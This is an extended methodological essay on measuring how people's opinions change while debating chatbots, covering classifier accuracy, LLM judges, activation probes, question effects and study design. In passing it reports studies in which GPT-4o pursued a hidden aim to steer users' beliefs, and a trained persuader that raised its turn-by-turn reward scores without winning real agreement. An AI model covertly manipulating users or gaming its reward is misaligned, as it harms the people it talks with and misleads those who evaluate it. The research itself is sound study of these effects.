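Neither difference is statistically significant. The comparison measures only what a debate added to reading a counter-argument and thinking about it, but Jiang and colleagues conclude that the debates barely shifted people's opinions. People in the standard group moved more than a fifth of the way across the scale on average, and 73 of the 166 people who chatted reported a change of opinion. A real effect is also possible, since at the upper end of the confidence interval the standard chatbot would have added 0.464 points, more than half of the change in the control group.

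These averages don't account for direction, so moving one point towards the chatbot's side counts the same as moving one point away. Most of the movement was probably towards the chatbot, because people had little room to go the other way. GPT-4o always started at one end of the scale, and people in the standard group started an average of 3.46 points away from it, close to the opposite end. Some movement towards the middle would occur even without persuasion, through regression to the mean.

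The conversion to five points also hid some changes and enlarged others. It merged ratings of 1 and 2, and of 3 and 4, so a move from 1 to 2 disappeared while a move from 2 to 3 counted as a full point. The conversion may therefore have removed matching changes in the ratings of some people whose messages became slightly more favourable.

### What the classifier read

Jiang and colleagues used another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, as a classifier to track people's positions between the two ratings. It received the topic, the scenario and the conversation, but not the ratings. The researchers treated the reasons each person wrote before and after the debate as that person's first and last messages. They then divided each conversation into overlapping parts, each containing a message from the person, the chatbot's reply and the person's next message.

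The classifier labeled each part by whether the person's next message agreed more with the proposal under debate, disagreed more, or showed no change. Someone who sent the minimum of five messages wrote seven texts, counting the reasons they gave before and after, and so received six labels.

The classifier received all the parts together and labelled them in a single output, so it had access to a person's final opinion when it labelled their first reply. This may have helped it interpret ambiguous remarks, but it could also have biased its labels for earlier replies toward that final opinion. A language model that writes six labels in a row may also make later labels consistent with earlier ones, as people do with their own answers.

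The share of labels that recorded a change was highest early in the chats and fell by an average of 1.6 percentage points per turn. The longest chats had 25 labels, so the trend line drops by about 38 points in total and must start at about 40% or higher, unless it falls below zero at the end. Jiang and colleagues infer that people were more willing to reconsider early on, even if they later reaffirmed their original view.

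Part of the decline may come from who was still chatting, since everyone contributed to the first six labels but only people who wrote many messages contributed to the twentieth. Those people may have been unusually committed to their side. The first label also differs from most of the others because it compares reasons written for the researchers with a reply to an opponent. A person may state a firm view to the researchers and then respond to an opponent's particular argument without having changed their mind.

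Jiang and colleagues' graph combines shifts for and against the proposal, so readers can't tell them apart. The classifier also had no control-group chats to label. Researchers could measure how many changes it reports when nobody is trying to persuade anyone by giving it conversations in which the chatbot only asks people to explain their views.

### Moved and returned, conceded, or misread

The early changes and the modest difference in ratings could both be accurate. A person might move towards the chatbot's position, think of objections and go back, so the final rating would show little of the change. The ratings that Moore and colleagues collected often showed an early shift and a partial return, although the questions themselves may have affected this pattern.

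GPT-4o's behaviour could have encouraged people to return to their original views. Its instructions allowed it to change its position if the person made good points, and it often did. By its own ratings, it moved an average of 1.19 points on the five-point scale in the standard group and 1.48 in the personalized group. In 89 of the 166 chats, the two sides ended closer together mainly because the chatbot had moved. Someone who had started to doubt their view might have regained confidence when the chatbot began to agree with them.

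People may also have conceded points without changing their beliefs. In a debate about whether online platforms should check users' ages with identity documents, the chatbot suggested putting an independent organisation in charge and asked what criteria it should meet. The participant replied that "a well-vetted third party would allay concerns" and listed requirements, such as being non-profit and non-partisan. The classifier recorded more agreement. The chatbot may have answered the participant's main objection, but someone who still opposed the checks could have written the same reply, because the chatbot had asked only how to make them acceptable.

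Social psychologists have long separated these possibilities. The textbook chapter *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming* calls a real change of opinion "private acceptance", as opposed to going along with others to be liked. In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard predicted that people would conform less to others' expectations if they believed nobody could identify their judgement. Participants may care less about a chatbot's approval than a friend's, but they had to keep the debate going for ten minutes, and granting a point is an easy way to do that.

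The classifier may also have labelled changes that were not in the text, possibly because its input included the chatbot's argument as well as the person's reply. A language model can predict whether an argument would persuade someone without seeing their response, and *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asked models to do this for replies to online posts. If GPT-4.1 did something similar, it might have labelled a neutral reply as a change because the preceding argument looked convincing. Removing the chatbot's messages and labelling the conversations again would show how much the labels depend on them.

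Researchers could help separate the explanations by privately asking some participants for a rating just after the classifier reports a change, and by having people label the same messages without seeing the classifier's labels.

| Explanation | Private rating during the chat | Independent human readers |
|---|---|---|
| The belief moved and later returned | Has moved | See a change |
| The person conceded a point without changing their belief | Has not moved | See a change |
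| The classifier erred | Has not moved | See no change |

The private rating is the weaker of these tests, because pressure to be consistent could keep people's ratings close to their first answers even if their beliefs had changed. Each of the three explanations may also be right for some people, so the results would show how common each one is.

The existing data could narrow the possibilities. People who moved and returned should have labels in both directions, such as "agrees more" early and "disagrees more" later. If few people have such a sequence, people returning to their original view can't explain many of the changes. Finding many such sequences would be less informative, because someone who conceded a point and then withdrew it would get the same labels. Researchers could also check whether people whose labels mostly point one way changed their ratings in that direction. Jiang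 and colleagues report neither analysis.

### What the 90.2% accuracy measures

Jiang and colleagues checked the classifier's labels in 25 randomly chosen conversations, 241 for people's messages and 216 for the chatbot's, and reported an accuracy of 90.2%. A label counted as correct if human readers, who had the same text as the classifier, agreed with it. If both misread Jonas's polite "fair point" as a change of mind, the label would still count as correct. The figure therefore measures how well the classifier detects changes in expressed stance as other readers see them, and doesn't directly measure belief.

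The check on the classifier is also stronger if readers label the conversations without seeing its labels first, because people tend to accept the suggestions they are given. According to the paper's main text, three authors reviewed the generated labels, but according to its appendix, one author labelled the conversations from scratch. A later version, *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), reports that one author reviewed the generated labels.

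Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured people's tendency to agree with labels they are shown. They had 410 people sort excerpts from community discussions by theme. When people worked unaided, GPT-4's labels scored an average of 0.47 against the majority's, where 1 is a perfect match. When other people saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the same labels scored 0.79. The task had 20 overlapping themes and the participants were paid online workers, so the effect on researchers choosing among three labels could be much smaller. Still, if the researchers in the 50-topic study could already see the labels they were reviewing, 90.2% is probably too high.

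An accuracy figure also depends on how often people change their minds. Suppose human readers find a change in 20 of 100 parts of a conversation. A program that always answered "no change" would be 80% accurate but would find none of the changes. A program with 90% accuracy makes ten errors, and if all ten are false alarms, it reports 30 changes where readers found 20. Jiang and colleagues do not break down the errors by label, so we can't tell from their accuracy figure whether the classifier found too many changes or too few.

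Errors of this kind would distort the number of changes more than the downward trend. If false alarms were equally common throughout the chats, they would raise the early and late figures alike and make the decline look flatter. They could create the decline only if they were concentrated in the early turns. The awkward first comparison, between written reasons and a chat reply, could cause some early false alarms, but not a decline that continues for 20 turns.

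For the trajectory of a single person, the errors matter much more. Someone with six labels has an accurate record only if all six are right. If each label has a 90.2% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance of this is

0.902⁶ ≈ 0.54

or 54%. For a chat with 25 labels, it is about 8%. The errors are probably not independent, because some people write more ambiguously than others and the classifier labels each conversation in one go. In that case, more than 54% of the six-label records would be free of errors, but the others would tend to contain several. Either way, researchers can trust the average trend more than a claim that a particular person changed their mind at the fourth message.

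### Directions do not add up to a belief

Even a perfect classifier would leave a gap, because the labels give the direction of a change but not its size. Ines, Jonas and Mara each went from 20 to 65 in the invented conversation about rush-hour charges. If a classifier could read their beliefs directly and never erred, it would produce these labels:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | "More" minus "less" | Actual change |
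|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | More | More | More | More | 4 | 45 |
| Jonas | No change | No change | More | No change | 1 | 45 |
| Mara | More | More | Less | Less | 0 | 45 |

Adding up the labels makes Ines look far more persuaded than Jonas, and makes Mara look as if she ended where she began. Someone who moved from 20 to 24, one point at a time, would have the same four labels as Ines. The labels can also miss a large change if it happens gradually. If a person's position moves by only three points between messages, any reader may see no difference from one message to the next. After ten such steps, the person has moved 30 points, but the record shows ten labels of "no change".

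The labels also don't show which side a person is on. "Agrees more" can describe a firm opponent who has softened slightly, a waverer who has just crossed the midpoint, or a supporter who has grown more enthusiastic. The ratings before and after the chat give the starting and final levels, but not how Ines's 45 points divide among her four labels. To work that out, a judge would have to estimate the person's position after each message, which is harder than saying whether two messages differ.

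### The chatbot asks questions too

Reading changes of mind from the text means people don't have to use a slider in the middle of the chat, but the chat itself can still include questions about their opinions. Jiang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to "use probing questions to encourage deeper thinking". With people who reported a change of opinion, its most common strategy was to ask what they thought, using phrases such as "What are your thoughts on ...?"

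Such a question may affect people much as a researcher's question does. Its effect is perhaps greater than a slider's, because it invites people to give reasons. *Quick question or intensive inquiry*, a study of anti-alcohol posters, reviews research on self-persuasion, in which people change their own opinions by giving talks or writing essays and arguments. People tend to choose the reasons they find most convincing, and they examine their own arguments less critically than other people's. They also have no outside pressure to resist.

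In *Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing*, Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues (2020) compared such self-generated arguments with ready-made ones in a field experiment on rule-following. People who read arguments for the rule and people who produced their own both followed it more often than a control group. Only those who produced their own arguments rated the rule as more important than the control group did.

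In that experiment, people argued for the rule because the researchers asked them to. A debating chatbot's question can prompt arguments for either side. If it asks an opponent of age checks for their thoughts, they will probably list objections and may become more confident in them. If it asks what a trustworthy checking organisation would look like, they have to think of ways to make the policy work. Jiang and colleagues' results would fit this difference. Among people who reported a change of opinion, 45% of the messages that asked for their thoughts came just before a label of change, compared with 83% of those that asked about organisations or sources.

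This is weak evidence that one kind of question persuades better. The changes could go in either direction, and the analysis left out everyone who had reported no change. A second GPT-4.1 classifier identified the chatbot's strategies, and when an author checked 50 of the chatbot's messages, 37 of the 106 strategies the classifier had marked were not there. A question can also reveal a position without changing it. Someone whose opinion shifted two messages earlier may first mention this when the chatbot asks, and the classifier that detects opinion changes will then date the shift to the wrong turn.

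Writing the reply may also commit people to a position, as writing justifications may have done in the murder case. Everyone in the chat groups wrote at least five replies. Comparing them with the control group can't isolate this effect, because people in the control group also wrote their reasons at the start and a note during the reflection period.

Whether researchers should try to remove these influences depends on what they want to study. When a chatbot asks people for their thoughts and gets them to write down a position, that is part of how it influences them, and removing its questions would show how a different chatbot affects people. A slider that appears between messages is added by the researchers, and people who use the same chatbot at home will never see it. This distinction depends on the source of the question, not its wording. A request to rate agreement from 0 to 100 would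 be part of a company chatbot's influence if the chatbot regularly asked its users for it, but it would be a measurement if researchers told the chatbot to ask only so that they could record the answer.

In Jiang and colleagues' study, the probing questions and people's replies were part of the debate, but the researchers also added questions of their own. At the start, they asked people to write down their reasons, which may have committed people to a side before GPT-4o wrote anything. In the personalized group, the chatbot also received those reasons, so the measurement shaped the arguments that people then read. During the debate, the chatbot's messages carried a button labelled "Persuasive?", which gave anyone who noticed it a reason to ask themselves, while still chatting, whether the chatbot was changing their mind.

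## What a language-model judge can recover from text

The GPT-4.1 classifier's 90.2% accuracy is the share of its labels that human readers accepted. To find out whether a language-model judge can recover what people believe, researchers need to compare its labels with something other than a reader's opinion. ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, provides one such comparison. People post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes a poster's view, the poster responds to it with a delta (Δ).

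### Predicting which replies earned a delta

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* tested eight language models on 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. The study left out deltas that came after further discussion, so each remaining delta reflects a single argument. The models read the post and one reply at a time, without the poster's response, and answered whether the reply would change the poster's view.

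Each model did this with two prompts. The first-person prompt told the model it was the poster and asked whether the reply had changed its view. The third-person prompt told the model it was an impartial observer and asked it to predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view.

Half the replies had earned a delta, so a model that guessed at random would be right about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

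kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they agree perfectly. With the first-person prompt, GPT-5.5 did best, at 58.9% correct. Since chance agreement is 50%, its kappa is (0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.178. GPT-4o-mini did worst, with a kappa of 0.079, or about 54% correct.

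The models differed more in the kind of mistake they made. The true positive rate is the share of replies with a delta for which a model predicted a change. The false positive rate is the share of replies without a delta for which it did the same. Because the two kinds of reply were equally common, kappa is simply the difference between these rates. The published error figures imply the following:

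| Model | Prompt | True positive rate | False positive rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | First-person | 38% | 27% | 0.11 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | First-person | 57% | 44% | 0.13 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | First-person | 84% | 75% | 0.09 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Third-person | 24% | 17% | 0.06 |

With the first-person prompt, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B, like GLM-4.7, missed more changes than they wrongly predicted. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, like Gemini, did the reverse. With the third-person prompt, all eight models predicted fewer changes, and all missed more than they wrongly predicted. Gemini predicted a change for about 80% of replies with the first-person prompt and about 20% with the third-person prompt, so a researcher using it to count changes of mind in the same text would get about four times as many with the first-person prompt.

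Predicting whether an argument will persuade a stranger may be hard for anyone, and the study did not have people attempt it, so the low kappas do not show that the models read badly. But the models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the post, whereas posters were more likely to give a delta to a reply that brought in new content.

The delta is also an imperfect measure of belief because it is a public self-report, made to the person whose argument it rewards. A poster may award one to be gracious or withhold one to save face. A missing delta is even harder to interpret, because the poster may not have read that reply or may have accepted its argument later in the discussion.

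### Agreement between judges

Researchers often check whether a judge gives the same text the same label each time, since an inconsistent judge is of little use. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested the consistency of a judge, Qwen3.5-397B, that labeled the stances of AI models rather than people. In each conversation, a simulated user pressed a model about a controversial topic, and the judge decided whether the model's last reply agreed with a claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused to engage.

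The researchers then changed the prompt so that the judge had to give its evidence and reasons before its verdict. It reached the same verdict as before in 275 of 299 conversations, or 92.0%. When four models judged 300 conversations, pairs of judges agreed on 77.7% to 90.0% of them, and all four agreed on 70.3%. Grok 4.2 differed most from the others, probably because it called 21% of the replies neutral, compared with 10–13% for the other judges.

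A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* ran the first-person test three times with each of eight models. GPT-4o-mini gave the most consistent answers, with a kappa of 0.900 across the three runs, but its answers matched the posters' deltas least well. The models also agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with the posters, with kappas from 0.190 to 0.548. They evidently share some mistakes, which a majority vote among several judges would not correct.

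### Agreement with human readers

Comparing a judge with human readers can reveal mistakes that several models share. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels with those of human coders for spoken conversations about feminism between people and GPT-4o. The labels described GPT-4o's rhetoric, for instance whether it praised the person's insight or changed the subject. The researchers coded 57 transcripts by hand, used 38 to refine Gemini's instructions and tested it on the other 19. In the test, Gemini agreed with the first human coder on 92.1% of labels and with a second, independent coder on 90.1%.

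Holding back some transcripts matters because a prompt adjusted to fit certain transcripts may work less well on others. But the figures concern what the AI did, which is visible in the transcript. They do not show how well Gemini would identify the person's stance. Some labels may also have been easy to get right. GPT-4o flattered or accommodated people in nearly every conversation, so a judge that always reported this would rarely be wrong about it.

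Human readers don't always agree on how to classify a text. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, two of the researchers sorted 100 posts by whether the main claim concerned a fact, a value or a policy, and their kappa was only 0.450. GPT-5.1's labels reached 0.454 with one of them and 0.683 with the other. The model agreed with each researcher at least as closely as they agreed with each other, but mainly because the two researchers disagreed so often. A judge's agreement with a person is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how well two people agree on the same texts.

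### Agreement with people's own reports

Human readers and a language model can misread Jonas's "fair point" in the same way. Detecting that mistake requires a report from Jonas himself, preferably one the chatbot cannot see.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) collected such reports for messages from ChangeMyView. Its 391 participants read three messages on each of three topics and rated their opinions on a five-point scale in a survey, where they had no audience to please. The study compared their responses with language models' simulations of them. When predicting the general public's views, the models overestimated how common neutral positions were. They also gave longer and more detailed reasons than people did for changing or keeping an opinion.

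*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) compared judges' estimates with participants' own ratings. Each of the 1,035 participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some groups, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, such as encouraging people to invest more. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for instance that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

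Four language models then read each transcript, along with the statement and the person's first rating, and estimated the second rating. The correlation between the estimated and actual changes ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. Adding information about the person's background and personality made little difference for most models.

These correlations were well above chance, but the estimates were not very useful for individuals. People's ratings moved up or down by an average of nearly 16 points, so always guessing "no change" would have been off by that much. GPT-4o's estimates were off by an average of 14.3 points, and the other three models' by 15.6 to 16.6. All four models did slightly better than the "no change" guess on a measure that gives more weight to large errors.

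Some of the correlation may not come from the conversation. A person whose first rating is 95 has almost no room to go up, so a model could predict the direction of many changes from the first rating alone. Giving the models the same ratings without the transcripts would show how much the text adds.

Shen and colleagues also tested existing tools for detecting manipulation on the same conversations. Most of the tools' scores had almost no relation to how far people's beliefs moved. The best was a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, with a correlation of only 0.137. A judge may correctly identify manipulative language and still fail to predict whether it changed the person's belief.

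These comparisons cover only the change over a whole conversation. Jiang and colleagues labelled each turn but had ratings only from before and after the debate. Moore and colleagues had a rating and a written reply for every turn, but they used a judge to score how human the conversations seemed, not to estimate people's beliefs. None of these studies compared a judge's estimate of a person's belief at each turn with that person's own rating. Moore and colleagues' data would allow this comparison, but people who had just given a rating might write replies that match it, which would make the judge look more accurate than it would be if people weren't asked for ratings.

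### How a judge can misread a person

Devil's advocacy can cause the opposite error to Jonas's politeness, because a person may argue against a claim to test it while accepting it. AI models also do this. In one transcript from Nogueira and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 writes in its fourth reply that it will stop playing devil's advocate. Before that statement, a reader would have had little reason to discount its objections, and a person arguing this way may never make such a statement.

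Many messages do not reveal a stance. If Ines asks how the discounts would work, she may be warming to the charge or looking for a flaw in it. A judge that must give a number will give one anyway. A "neutral" label would cover both people who see merit on both sides and people whose opinion is impossible to tell. A separate "cannot tell" option would distinguish these two groups and show how much of a trajectory is based on evidence.

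Hindsight may have influenced the GPT-4.1 classifier's labels, but it is easier to prevent. In a separate test of 300 conversations, Nogueira and colleagues gave the judge only the text up to the turn in question. This requires one request per turn instead of one per conversation.

The GPT-4.1 classifier may also have inferred some changes from the strength of the chatbot's arguments instead of from people's words. This error is hard to notice because good arguments often do persuade people. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, show that a model can give a plausible stance label for a message it has not read. They gave language models Reddit conversations about AI systems such as Claude and DeepSeek, stopping just before a user's last message, and asked whether that user was negative, neutral or positive about the system. In their main test,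 the models' answers matched 77.6% of the labels that a model gave after reading the last message.

Zhang and colleagues then rewrote the message another person had sent just before the user's, leaving the user's own words unchanged. They scored an inferred negative stance as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as 1. The average was 0.179 for the original conversations. Paraphrasing the other person's message hardly changed it, but adding arguments in favour of the AI system raised it by 0.080, equivalent to moving eight in every hundred users up one category. The paper reports this as a 44.8% increase, which sounds larger because the starting average was close to zero.

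Real users might also have become more positive after reading the extra arguments, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. The shift is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but it becomes one when researchers treat the result as a measurement of what a particular person thinks, because nothing that person wrote has changed.

Researchers could check whether a judge relies on the chatbot's messages by removing them, or by giving the judge only those messages. If the judge reports nearly the same changes from the chatbot's messages alone as from the full text, its labels depend little on what the person wrote. In the similar ChangeMyView test, the models saw the argument but not the response, and their predictions were only slightly better than chance.

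A judge that sees only the person's messages can also misread them, because "Yes, that would help" means little without the question it answers. Researchers could keep the chatbot's questions and remove its arguments, or replace a strong argument with a weak one and leave the person's reply unchanged. If the judge's label then changes, the argument must have influenced it, but the new label may not be a mistake, since a reply can mean something different after a different message.

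### When real changes are rare

Even an accurate judge will report many changes that did not happen if real changes are rare. Suppose people change their minds in 10% of turns, and the judge is right 90% of the time whether or not there was a change. In 1,000 turns, the judge finds 90 of the 100 real changes. It also reports a change in 10% of the other 900 turns, which adds 90 false alarms, so half of the 180 changes it reports did not happen.

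With the same judge, the result depends heavily on how common real changes are:

| Real changes in 1,000 turns | Found | False alarms | Share of reported changes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 84% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 21% |

False alarms make it harder to find out which messages change minds. Suppose that 40% of real changes follow an appeal to what the neighbours think, compared with 20% of other turns. If half of the reported changes are false and false alarms occur at random, only 30% of the reported changes will follow such an appeal, so its effect will look half as large. The error is worse if false alarms occur mostly after arguments that the judge would rate as convincing, because those arguments will appear to change minds even if they have no effect on anyone.

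Requiring two judges to agree would help if their mistakes were independent. In the example with 100 real changes, both judges would find 81 of them and both would raise a false alarm in nine turns, so 10% of the reported changes would be false. But the ChangeMyView models tended to make the same mistakes, so a second model would probably remove fewer false alarms than this. People's own ratings are a better basis for correcting a judge's scores, because people do not have to infer their own opinions from the text.

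### Reading a model's internal state

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a linear probe, a formula that estimates a probability from a weighted sum of these numbers. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) used this method to estimate after every turn whether one speaker had persuaded the other. GPT-4o wrote the training dialogues, about 100 in which the persuasion succeeded and 100 in which it failed. The activations came from a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, as it processed these dialogues.

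The probe therefore measures activations inside a model processing the conversation, not anything inside the person being persuaded, so like any other judge it can only use what the text reveals. Its main advantage is that, if the activations are already available, applying it takes far less computation than prompting a language model about every turn.

Jaipersaud and colleagues tested the probe on conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, and compared its estimates with whether the second person decided to donate. Most of these attempts had succeeded, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write additional failed ones. The probe was most accurate around the middle of the conversations, where people usually said whether they would give. In one failed attempt, its estimate fell sharply when the person being asked said they chose their charities independently. It rose again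 when the speakers wished each other a nice day at the end, because the probe misclassified the polite goodbye as persuasion.

A decision to donate is a better check on the probe's estimate than another reader's opinion, but it is not a report of belief. Someone may give to end an awkward conversation, or may have planned to give all along. The test also had only one outcome per conversation, so it could not show whether the estimate was right at each turn.

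*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracks a simulated person's state through a conversation. A language model, Qwen3-14B, plays someone with hidden reasons for resisting a proposal. After each of its replies, the software asks it yes-or-no questions in a temporary copy of the conversation and records the probability the model assigns to each answer. The paper calls these questions "probes", but they are not trained on any data, and the method does not read activations.

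The three questions are whether the persuader has understood the person's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the person is more open to the proposal than before. The score for each is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The average of the three scores serves as the simulated person's belief.

Liu and colleagues used changes in this average to train another model to persuade. The trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for a version trained without the turn-by-turn scores. Within two or three turns, the scores usually distinguished conversations that would end in agreement from the others.

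The scores are a crude measure of belief. About 83% were above 0.95 or below −0.95, so they worked more like a yes-or-no answer than a scale from 0 to 100. They could also rise without full agreement. When the researchers doubled the weight of the turn-by-turn scores in training, the persuader raised the average score just as far but won full agreement in only 30.0% of scenarios.

Liu and colleagues checked the scores against the decisions the simulated people made at the end of the conversations. They did not compare the scores with any human's report, and they note that the scores are self-reports by a simulated person.

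## A study design that measures the effect of asking

Asking people what they believe can change the belief or their later answers, and a judge can misread what they write. Researchers could measure the effect of asking by randomly varying the asking schedule (the turns after which each participant rates the claim), and use the results to reduce the judge's errors. The study below is a proposal that combines known methods, and its results are invented.

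### Five schedules for one conversation

A few days before the chat, participants rate a dozen statements from 0 to 100. One of them is that cities should charge drivers to enter the centre at rush hour. Later, everyone has a four-turn conversation with a chatbot that argues for the charge, whatever they think of it, and never receives their ratings. The software assigns each person at random to one of five groups. One group rates the claim after every turn. Three groups rate it after only one of the first three turns and then again at the end, and the last group rates it only at the end. The average ratings might look like this:

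| Group | Days before | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 40 | 47 | 51 | 54 | 55 |
| Turn 1 and end | 40 | 47 | | | 59 |
| Turn 2 and end | 40 | | 53 | | 59 |
| Turn 3 and end | 40 | | | 58 | 58 |
| End only | 40 | | | | 60 |

The last four groups together show how the average rating changes during the chat. Each person's first rating in the chat comes before any other question there could have affected it, and the four groups' first ratings average 47, 53, 58 and 60. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so the people who first answered after the second turn would have averaged about 47 if the software had asked them after the first.

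The effect of asking is the first group's final rating minus the last group's, 55 − 60 = −5. The conversation moved people by 20 points without interruption and by 15 when they rated the claim after every turn. The gap between the two groups grew from 0 after the first turn to 2 points after the second and 4 after the third. Any gap after the first turn should be due to chance, because the two groups have had the same experience up to then. The final ratings of the three middle groups show the effect of a single question, which is worth measuring separately because one extra question in the murder-case replication seemed to have the opposite effect to many.

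With this design, most participants have no individual trajectory. Suppose the averages after three turns are 35, 50 and 65, from a start of 20. Everyone may have moved by 15 points at each turn, or a different third of the people may have jumped by 45 points at each turn. The spread of the answers would help distinguish the two cases, since in the second the ratings after the first turn would form two clusters, at 20 and 65. But it wouldn't show at which turn a particular person jumped. Only the group asked after every turn shows that, and its trajectories include any effect of the questions.

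The 5-point gap could mean that the questions changed people's beliefs, or only that they changed people's reports. Researchers could ask everyone again a week later, when people will have forgotten many of their answers. If the every-turn group is still lower, the questions probably kept its beliefs from rising as much. If the gap has closed, the result is harder to interpret, because the effect of the whole conversation may have worn off. Participants could also divide a small sum of money between a campaign for the charge and a campaign against it, which would provide a measure that doesn't depend on the slider.

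All groups should receive the same instructions, for example that the chat may pause for questions. In their guidance on measurement reactions in medical trials, French and colleagues warn that people can react to expecting a measurement as well as to the measurement itself. If only the every-turn group expected questions, the gap between it and the other groups would include the effect of expecting them. Giving everyone the same instructions removes that effect from the comparison, but it may still influence all five groups. Measuring it would require a sixth group that expects no questions.

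French and colleagues also point out that burdensome measurement can make people drop out. If the people most annoyed by the questions leave the every-turn group, that group is no longer comparable with the others. Researchers should therefore try to get a final rating from everyone they assigned, including people who left the chat early.

Some economists have used a simpler design, asking about beliefs only in a separate experiment. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) studied how groups learn to cooperate when a project pays off only if every member contributes. The main experiment didn't ask about beliefs, but an otherwise similar supplementary experiment asked people in every period how likely the others were to contribute. This keeps the questions from affecting the main results. But the two experiments can differ in their participants and in other ways, so comparing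 them would be a weaker test of the effect of asking than random assignment within one study.

### The Solomon four-group design

The idea of randomizing the question itself dates from 1949, when the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design with four groups. Half the participants receive a treatment and half do not, and within each half, only some answer questions beforehand. Everyone answers at the end. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, recommend comparing the four final averages:

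| | Treatment | No treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Questions beforehand | A | B |
| No questions beforehand | C | D |

The treatment's effect is A − B among people who answered questions beforehand and C − D among people who did not. If the two differ, answering the questions changed the treatment's effect.

Campbell and Stanley thought this mattered especially in research on attitudes. They imagined an audience watching *Gentleman's Agreement*, a film against antisemitism, straight after a 100-item test of antisemitic attitudes. The test would make sure that viewers noticed the film's message, when some might otherwise have just enjoyed the love story. But the few experiments they could cite found either no such effect or the reverse. In one, earlier questions seemed to make films less persuasive. Some of the later survey experiments also found smaller effects after a first question.

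The five-group study randomizes questions during the treatment, but it lacks Solomon's untreated groups. Researchers could add two groups that chat about pets, one rating the rush-hour charge after every turn and one only at the end. Suppose both finish at 41. The persuasive chat then raises the rating by 55 − 41 = 14 points with the questions during the chat and 60 − 41 = 19 without them, so subtracting the pet groups' rating doesn't remove the effect of asking. To test whether the rating from days before also has an effect, researchers could leave the claim out of the earlier survey for a random half of the participants.

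Few researchers have used Solomon's design to study behaviour outside the laboratory. McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials*, found only ten suitable studies, six of them in schools. Two of these show how differently the questions can work:

| Study | Answered questions beforehand | Effect of the treatment |
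|---|---|---|
| Norwegian students trained to teach their peers about sex: condom use | Yes | 70% against 51% |
| | No | 43% against 52% |
| Cherokee women who received home visits about cervical screening: attendance | Yes | 71% against 65% |
| | No | 76% against 63% |

The training in Norway appeared to help only students who had first filled in an 80-item questionnaire. In the screening study, the visits appeared to help more when no interview had preceded them. Neither result is strong. The smallest Norwegian group had 49 people and the pattern was no longer significant after a year, while the difference in the screening study could be due to chance. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to say whether questions bias such trials. They suggest that the design is rare because it looks complicated and needs many participants. They also note that several researchers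 who used it analysed it wrongly.

French and colleagues consider this design worth the effort only when a study has several warning signs. A chat study with a rating after every turn has many of them: it repeats the measurement, relies on self-reports, follows people for a short time and measures how the treatment works while it is still going on. For less worrying cases, they suggest a small study of reactivity inside a larger trial. Researchers who are already running a chat study could ask a tenth of their participants for ratings on a different schedule. The result would be imprecise, but researchers could pool results from several studies.

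They also advise asking only some participants about how a treatment works, as the proposed design does with its single-turn groups. They recommend measuring all groups of a trial in the same way, so a study that compares two chatbots should give each chatbot's users the same mix of schedules.

### How many people

The number of participants depends mainly on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is

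people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / effect²

SD is the standard deviation of the final ratings. The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, so it would detect a real effect of that size in 80% of repetitions. With an SD of 25 points and an effect of 5 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 25 = 392.

| Effect of asking | People per group |
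|---|---|
| 10 points | 98 |
| 5 points | 392 |
| 3 points | 1,089 |
| 2 points | 2,450 |

Halving the effect quadruples the required sample size. The smaller effects are realistic. If a conversation moves people by 10 points and the questions reduce that by a fifth, as the extra question did in the large survey experiments, the effect of asking is only 2 points. *From question-behaviour effects in trials to the social psychology of research participation* (McCambridge, 2015) argues that even small effects of questions threaten a trial's conclusions. According to *In randomization we trust*, the problem is acute in trials of brief advice about alcohol, where the advice also has small effects.

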